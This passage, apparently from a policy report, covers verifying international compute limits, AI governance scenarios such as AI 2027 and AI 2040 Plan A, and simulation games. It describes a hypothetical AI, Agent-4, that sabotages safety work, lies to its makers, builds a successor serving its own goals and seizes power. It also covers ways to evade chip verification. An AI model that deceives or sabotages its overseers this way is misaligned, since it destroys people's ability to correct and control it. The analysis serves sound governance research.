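People can reveal violations that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviews in neutral places and asylum for anyone who reports a violation. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it that year. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%.

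A government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families, so the real chances might be much lower. Small projects are also the ones satellites are most likely to miss. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work.

### The estimated lead times

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in November 2024 how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to design and put into use. "High" feasibility means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needed some innovation, which 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The last column shows how ready Barnett and colleagues, in 2025, considered the most similar measure on their own list.

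| Mechanism | Feasibility | Lead time | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | High |
| Inspection of chip factories | High | Under 1 year | Medium |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year | High |
| Joint control of data-centre entrances | High | Under 2 years | High |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High | 2–4 years | Low |
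| Slow links between pods of chips | High | 1–2 years | High |
| Power and network sensors | High | 1–2 years | High |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Not rated |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | Medium | 1–6 years | Not rated |
| Secure processor, including for existing chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Low |
| Communication limits built into new chips | Medium | 3–5 years | Low |
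| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Not rated |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year | Not rated |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | High |

These lead times are best read as the shortest plausible ones. They assume that governments around the world treat AI as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after 11 September 2001, and that they can easily put thousands of people to work. Scher and Thiergart call the assumptions "very optimistic". They made the estimates quickly, have low confidence in most of them, and leave out the years that governments might spend negotiating.

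Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, network taps and sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). The layers that depend on people could come first, providing some assurance with little preparation. Cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers had made substantial progress. A combination of layers could still be strong. For example, three independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But interviews and whistleblower programmes are not fully independent, since a small and loyal team could defeat both.

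If governments had begun in November 2024 with the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume, they could by now have had every mechanism with a lead time of up to two years. The clearest progress has been on locating chips, which the United States wanted to do for its own export controls. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that researchers had proposed methods for tracking new chips and monitoring known ones but had not finished working them out. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has a relatively small budget, outdated technology and no system for accrediting private auditors.

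The engineering estimates support Martin and Kelly's claim that outsiders could verify limits on frontier development, at least for large, declared data centres in countries whose governments accept intrusive inspections. The estimates give much less support to the claim for small or hidden data centres.

### Why new chips take years to matter

A safeguard built into new chips doesn't cover chips already in use. Suppose every new chip has the safeguard from some date on, no old chips are retired, and the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the new chips provide a fraction 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ of that computing power. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast of tenfold growth in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. The slower rates in the table are hypothetical.

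| Yearly growth in computing power | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years | Share after 4 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 68% | 90% | 99% | 2 years |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 94% | 3.3 years |
| 1.3-fold | 23% | 41% | 65% | 8.8 years |

Scher and Thiergart think that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. If that work began in January 2027 and took exactly two years, the more secure chips would provide 90% of computing power by January 2031 at the fastest rate, by spring 2032 at the middle rate and by late 2037 at the slowest. A treaty that capped chip production could bring about the slowest case, because the cap would also delay the spread of the more secure chips.

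Even if 90% of the world's computing power had the safeguard, the remaining 10% would be a large gap. If total computing power had grown tenfold since the safeguard was introduced, that 10% would equal all the computing power the world had at the time. Today's chips can train frontier models, so governments would have to keep them in monitored buildings, scrap them or modify them.

Modifying existing hardware could be quicker than replacing it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop a secure box for location checks in one to two years, and that producing and fitting the boxes would take another year. Inspectors would first have to find the world's 20.2 million chips. If each box held a server with eight chips, about 2.5 million boxes would be needed, or nearly 7,000 a day for a year.

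### An agreement that starts with crude checks

Governments could begin before the best methods are ready if they accepted cruder limits at first. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up" plan for leaders who act only after serious harm. It starts with an emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of computing power. Together, this plan and Scher and Thiergart's lead times suggest introducing an agreement in stages.

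In the first months, each country would protect whistleblowers, declare its data centres, and let inspectors count the chips in them. It would switch off any large cluster whose work it couldn't account for. Inspectors can confirm that a cluster is off without reading any code. The countries could also stop producing advanced AI chips. Barnett and colleagues think rivals could easily verify this halt for themselves because the factories are large and few.

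Within about two years, entrance controls and slow links between pods could let most idle chips go back to serving customers. Trusted data centres and secure add-on processors might follow two to six years after the start, and would also let inspectors approve some training. Secure new chips could later replace some inspectors.

Better verification would therefore make cheating harder and allow more use of AI. The early stages would be the most disruptive, because governments would have to stop a lot of harmless work that they couldn't distinguish from a violation. That is a good reason to do the research before anyone needs it. If the United States and China signed an agreement at the end of 2030, in line with Guest's central estimate, engineers who started in January 2027 could by then have finished anything that takes less than four years to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends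 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either country to a limit.

### Military sites, smuggling and secrecy

No government will want foreign inspectors walking around its military bases. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which they think would take one to two years to arrange. This would let inspectors visit the data centres without entering those sites, but it wouldn't resolve what to do about military work on the chips. If a country insisted on exempting its military chips, it could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months with only 10,000 H100s.

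Smuggling is another objection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is worth having if it makes evasion harder, even if some people still evade it. That is a good answer for export controls, where each chip stopped is a small gain, but a weaker one for a treaty, because a single successful violation could produce a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart set a much higher standard, under which having to cheat should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

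The checks could also expose trade secrets or give too much power to whoever ran them. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would also use technology that keeps code and models confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Barnett and colleagues argue that controlling dangerous AI after somebody has built it would take far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. This argument will persuade people who already expect such systems soon, but others will think foreign inspectors in data centres are a lot to accept for protection against a danger that may never arrive.

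## Scenarios and simulation games

Estimates of lead time usually cover a single law, treaty or technical check. In a crisis, a government would need several of these in the right order, while companies and rival states reacted to each step. Researchers study such sequences by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold, and by running games in which people play presidents, chief executives or generals.

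A scenario mainly tests whether a sequence of events is coherent. Anyone who writes "the two countries then verified the agreement" has to decide who inspected what, how long it took and why neither side cheated. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny", and Lawfare describes it as testing a policy by describing in detail how it may work in practice. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the project argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

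Passing this test doesn't make a scenario likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 35% chance of happening. Every further detail lowers the figure, even though details make a story easier to believe.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), was written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field and uses each of its models to help build the next. The US government gradually learns what is happening.

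| 2027 | OpenBrain's AI | US government |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 triples the speed of research into better algorithms | A few dozen officials know what it can do |
| February | Agent-2 hacks nearly as well as the best people, and China steals it | Adds security requirements to a Pentagon contract |
| May | Agent-3 has automated coding | Requires security clearances for OpenBrain's staff |
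| August | Algorithmic research runs 25 times as fast | Draws up plans for seizing rivals' data centres and shutting down a rogue AI |
| October | Agent-4, a better researcher than any human, seems to be sabotaging safety work | Creates an Oversight Committee after a leak to the press |

Officials set up the committee of company and government representatives in almost no time, because they only have to amend a contract from 2026. The committee then has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two.

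In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. In November a frightened Chinese government offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because the United States is winning. AI 2027 judges that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

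In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and its lead over China shrinks. To protect that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. China still catches up in December, but the extra computing power slowly puts OpenBrain ahead again. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under the control of a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials.

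The two endings differ because two committee members vote differently. The close vote is a way to split the story, not a forecast, but it shows how much the outcome in the scenario depends on somebody having the authority to stop a model. In the race ending, that authority lasts only about two months before it becomes useless.

Even in the slowdown ending, people fail to negotiate a treaty in time. Diplomats consider several treaties in December 2027, including one that would create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Engineers think tamper-resistant monitors on the chips could work, but neither government is convinced that the monitors would stop the other from cheating. The two governments do nothing until July 2028, when their countries' AI systems settle the terms largely between themselves.

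MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but treats only the race ending as realistic, because the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the slowdown either. They wrote it as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, including the government's late start.

The timing depends almost entirely on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. In the race ending of AI 2027, AI goes from automated coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says progress that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, those nine months would become nearly four years, long enough to pass a law like California's SB 53 and hire a small regulator. At five times the speed, they would become less than two months, and only existing powers would be useful.

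### AI 2027 against events so far

Enough time has passed to check the early part of the scenario.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on AI research | Overall progress about 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2026 | About 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic, as the AI Futures Project reads METR's evidence |
| Leading companies | One, with the others 3 to 9 months behind | Several competing closely |
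| How the public learns of an AI out of control | A leak in October 2027 | OpenAI's own disclosure in July 2026 |
| Laws on frontier developers | None that affect the story | In force in the EU and California |
| China | Starts nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 | No public sign that its leading companies have merged |
| US-China diplomacy | Officials consider a treaty in August 2027, and Chinese overtures fail | A dialogue and an alert channel, agreed in September 2026 |

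The 1.5 in the first row rests on the assumption that AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic research, which is counted as about half of all progress. On this measure, events have caught up with the scenario, although measurable progress in 2025 lagged behind it. The scenario's record looked worse a year ago. When the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* appeared in January 2026, the scenario's writers had delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. They have since brought their forecasts forward again.

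The scenario underestimated governance in some ways and overestimated it in others. It predicted less law than there turned out to be, and it did not predict that a company would announce its own failure. But it also predicted that the government would put its own people inside the leading company within weeks of a scandal, whereas after the July breach the White House took 70 days to produce a voluntary accord.

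In the story, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's testing institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as public release, so the British government knows nothing about the models used inside the company. The AI Act's research exemption may leave the EU with a similar gap.

The number of leading companies matters a great deal for policy. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story so that two strong competitors are a month behind OpenBrain. A committee inside one company couldn't slow the other two, so a government would need a law or an order that covered all three.

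Most of the scenario's political events take place in 2027, so they can't be checked yet. The scenario may also have influenced the people it is about. Vice President JD Vance has read it. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. If a scenario like this persuades officials to act early, it will look like a poor forecast.

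### AI 2040: a slowdown by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario meant as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project's researchers told Axios that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on both scenarios, explains the rules of the exercise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would and cheat when it suits them. The main steps are:

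- In 2028, AI becomes a central issue in the US presidential election.
- In 2029, the United States and China make a deal. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect.
- In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate, and companies go on training and selling models beneath it.
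- In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and set enormous numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment.
- Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Computing power would keep growing during such a pause, so if the deal collapsed, both sides could race with 10 or even 100 times as much of it as before. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes making the new capacity easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could disable the other's sites without attacking its homeland.

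The plan also accounts for the risk that governments go too slowly. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last START treaty expired in 2026. Better algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous model on a university's computers, and inspectors could not then keep up. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

Hidden chips are the third reason for haste. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. But with 20.2 million frontier chips in existence today, the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s and worked together, they could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Koopmanschap and Barten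 expected about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, more than three times that number.

The plan requires only that a secret project be too slow to catch up with the open ones. Even that may be optimistic, because the deal would make companies publish their research methods, and a secret project could copy every improvement. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about secret projects while writing and remains very uncertain about them. This is probably the plan's most important technical weakness, since a government that thought a secret project might catch up would have good reason not to sign.

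The dates are also tight. Even if both governments were already very worried, Guest's central estimate is that they would sign an agreement at the end of 2030. That is a year or more after the deal in the story, and about when its writers expected superintelligence without a deal. The project's forecasters now think AI could well surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Plan A calls for a pause at that level in the mid-2030s, so the companies might reach it before the negotiators met.

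Kokotajlo has already changed the order of the steps. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded a few days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, he favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who build heavily on American progress. This version can start with an ordinary law or order, without the years of negotiation that Plan A needs first.

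The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan as better than the alternatives, which is a reasonable standard for a plan but doesn't make the story a forecast.

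Critics have focused more on the politics than the engineering. One reader of the project's announcement objected that the plan needs leaders who, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also thought that a government frightened enough to make such a deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubts that anything so strange will persuade policymakers. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

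Others ask what happens if AI never accelerates as predicted. Alexander expects cancer to be cured by 2035 even with Plan A's slowdown, and concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI is on course to produce only some useful inventions in the 2040s. Readers replied that in that case a slowdown would have delayed those inventions for no reason.

### Choosing a strategy before the facts are in

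*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each follow a single path. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four broad paths that governments might take and rates how dangerous each is.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad regime that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
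| Light-touch regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The "off switch" is the laws, institutions and technical methods that governments would need to stop frontier development everywhere. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. If governments used it, the halt might last for decades. Light-touch regulation is the default, but Barnett and Scher don't think it can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough to their armies and economies.

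The threat of sabotage would slow AI down without a treaty, as long as each country feared that its rivals would damage a project that got too far ahead. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for foreign spies to see what each project was doing. That balance could hold while training needs many thousands of chips in one place, but it might not last if algorithms improve.

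The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, whose institute expects superintelligence to cause extinction by default. The halt's low scores depend on the assumption that governments can enforce it, though Barnett and Scher do list drawbacks of a halt, including that it would delay benefits and be difficult to implement. Someone who thought alignment was fairly easy would rate the national project much less harshly.

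A 2024 comparison of three strategies, which Barnett and Scher name among the earlier work closest to theirs, treats such beliefs as variables. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI through national laws and international standards, and leave several trustworthy developers in the lead. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take over or direct their AI companies and race to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium stops development beyond a certain level. The best choice depends on how soon AI will be able to do any remote job and how hard it is to align.

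| Time left | Alignment fairly easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, with much stronger rules | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

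When there is extremely little time, the comparison favours a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because misuse and war would still be serious dangers. The grid also assumes that the reader starts out indifferent between the strategies. Someone who expects a national project to cause a war should still avoid such a project in most of the top row.

Most of what governments have built so far, such as disclosure laws, testing institutes and summits, belongs to the cooperative development strategy. If AI automates most AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s, the world is in the top row, where that strategy works worst. Governments may need a moratorium more if they have less time, but the comparison rates it as the hardest of the three strategies to bring about.

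Cooperative development keeps the other options open, because a government can later tighten its rules until they amount to a moratorium, or take over its AI companies. Turning back from a national race is much harder, because by then rivals will be racing too. Leaving a moratorium can also be dangerous if chips have improved in the meantime, which is the problem Kokotajlo's kill switches are meant to solve. This supports starting with ordinary regulation, provided governments prepare the stronger measures at the same time.

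### If progress stalls

Official scenarios tend to cover a wider range of speeds. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In one, developers release powerful but unpredictable open models in the late 2020s, and misuse and accidents do serious harm. In another, a system has become so general that nobody can test it for every use. A third concerns job losses, and a fourth concerns the widespread use of many moderately capable tools.

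In the fifth scenario, "AI Disappoints", the frontier has moved only a little beyond the chatbots of 2023, businesses struggle to make use of AI, and investors lose interest. A government would then have time to pass laws in the normal way and see how they worked. A costly international inspectorate would have been a mistake, and strict licensing might have made the technology even less useful.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also allows for slow progress. It arranges five scenarios by whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and by whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. Where progress levels off, companies develop narrower systems for particular jobs.

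Neither set gives a government much help with probabilities, because the scenarios were chosen to cover a range. "AI Disappoints" is also partly out of date. Progress could still stop, but models can already break into well-defended companies and write most of a leading developer's code. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change society about as much as the internet did. A plateau would give governments more time to work out how to govern the most dangerous models, but existing models would still give them plenty to deal with.

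### What holds across the scenarios

| Analysis | Speed of AI progress | When institutions exist | What they can do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Superintelligence in December 2027 | October 2027 | Stop one company's model, but choose not to | Extinction in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Superintelligence in April 2028 | October 2027 | Stop the model and combine the companies | Humanity survives, with a small committee in charge |
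| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040 | About 2029 | Track chips, inspect data centres, limit capabilities | Aligned AI and great wealth |
| Barnett and Scher's halt | Fast until governments stop it | Before anyone uses them | Stop dangerous development worldwide | A halt, perhaps for decades |
| Barnett and Scher's other paths | Fast, or slowed by sabotage | Late or in part | Run a national project, regulate lightly or threaten rivals | Too much risk, in their view |
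| Three strategies | From under 5 to over 20 years | Depends on the strategy | Regulate, race or halt | No single ending |
| UK government, "AI Disappoints" | Slow | Ordinary laws arrive in time | Regulate particular uses | Modest benefits and harms |

In every fast scenario that ends well, the government relies on something it had before the emergency, such as a contract, an old statute or a tested way to monitor chips. Governments also need to know what companies are doing internally. In *AI 2027* the government finds out too late, while under Plan A companies must publish their methods. Both conclusions still hold if progress is slower, though mistakes would be easier to correct.

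This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, and Larsen used to work at MIRI. They share with Barnett and Scher a view of AI that many experts reject, so the four scenarios are closer to one opinion than to four independent ones.

Other conclusions each depend on a single assumption. The case for acting by about 2029 depends on AI research speeding up sharply once AI does most of it. If it doesn't, acting by then is no longer urgent, and careful legislation looks better than emergency powers. The case for a halt rather than a national project depends on alignment being hard.

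The most fragile assumption is that dangerous models will continue to need huge numbers of chips. Plan A and the halt both fail without it. Neither scenario disputes this, so both call for governments to start while data centres are still large and easy to find. The shared assumption also means that a government shouldn't treat either plan as a backup for the other.

### What players do in simulation games

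A single author decides how everyone in a scenario behaves, but in a simulation game people with different aims make those decisions, and they may do things that no author would have thought of.

The longest-running series on AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams of players represent governments and AI companies. In each round, the teams choose policies and research to fund, and facilitators work out the results, partly with dice. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games held over four years with players from universities, governments, companies and elsewhere.

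Competition between teams to build advanced AI was often destabilising well before anyone had built the most powerful systems. Players regularly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Stolen technology or an unexpected crisis could quickly upset a team's plans. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The designers also came to think that no outcome was inevitable.

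The AI Futures Project ran roughly 25 exercises for a different purpose, to help it write *AI 2027*. Its researchers found that running the games made them be much more concrete than people usually are in discussion. The exercises could help them imagine how a president might react to a sudden acceleration in AI progress, but couldn't provide evidence that the acceleration would happen, because the researchers had chosen how fast AI would improve in the games.

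RAND, an American research organisation, has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, at first about nuclear weapons and later about cyberattacks. The players face a crisis and then a worse one. They then return to the present and decide what the government should have prepared. In 2025 RAND published lessons from "Day After" exercises about advanced AI. In one, the players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks, possibly carried out by AI, on American infrastructure.

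The right response depended heavily on whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or the AI itself was behind the attacks, and the players had no quick way to find out. They needed experts who could analyse the AI, ready-made plans for containing it and secure ways to talk to companies and other governments. A government can't create any of these during an emergency that lasts a few days. RAND's method is well suited to finding such gaps, because players are asked in the last stage what they wish they had prepared.

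The facilitators' rules affect some results much more than others. Suppose a team that races has a one-in-six chance of causing a disaster in each round. The chance of at least one disaster in five rounds is then 60%. If the facilitators set the chance at one in twenty instead, it is 23%. Players could behave identically in both games, so the share of games that end in disaster mostly reflects the facilitators' opinion of the risk.

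The length of a round matters just as much. If AI overtakes its makers in the fourth round, players have time for diplomacy when a treaty takes one round to negotiate, but will probably give up on it when it takes three. An observer might then conclude that governments don't cooperate. Playing 43 games instead of 10 makes the result more precise but doesn't remove a bias that every game shares.

How players treat one another is better evidence, since the rules don't require a team to distrust its rival or hide a discovery. Even this evidence is limited, because volunteers spending a day on AI risk don't face the donors, elections and many other problems that a president does. Knowing that nobody will die may make players more willing to gamble than real leaders would be, while knowing that the game is about AI danger may make them more careful.

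Games are most useful for finding gaps, but someone then has to fix them. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were confused about who was in charge, and the government lacked money and equipment for the response. The department had a draft report by October, but most of the problems remained when the first American case of Covid-19 came three months later.
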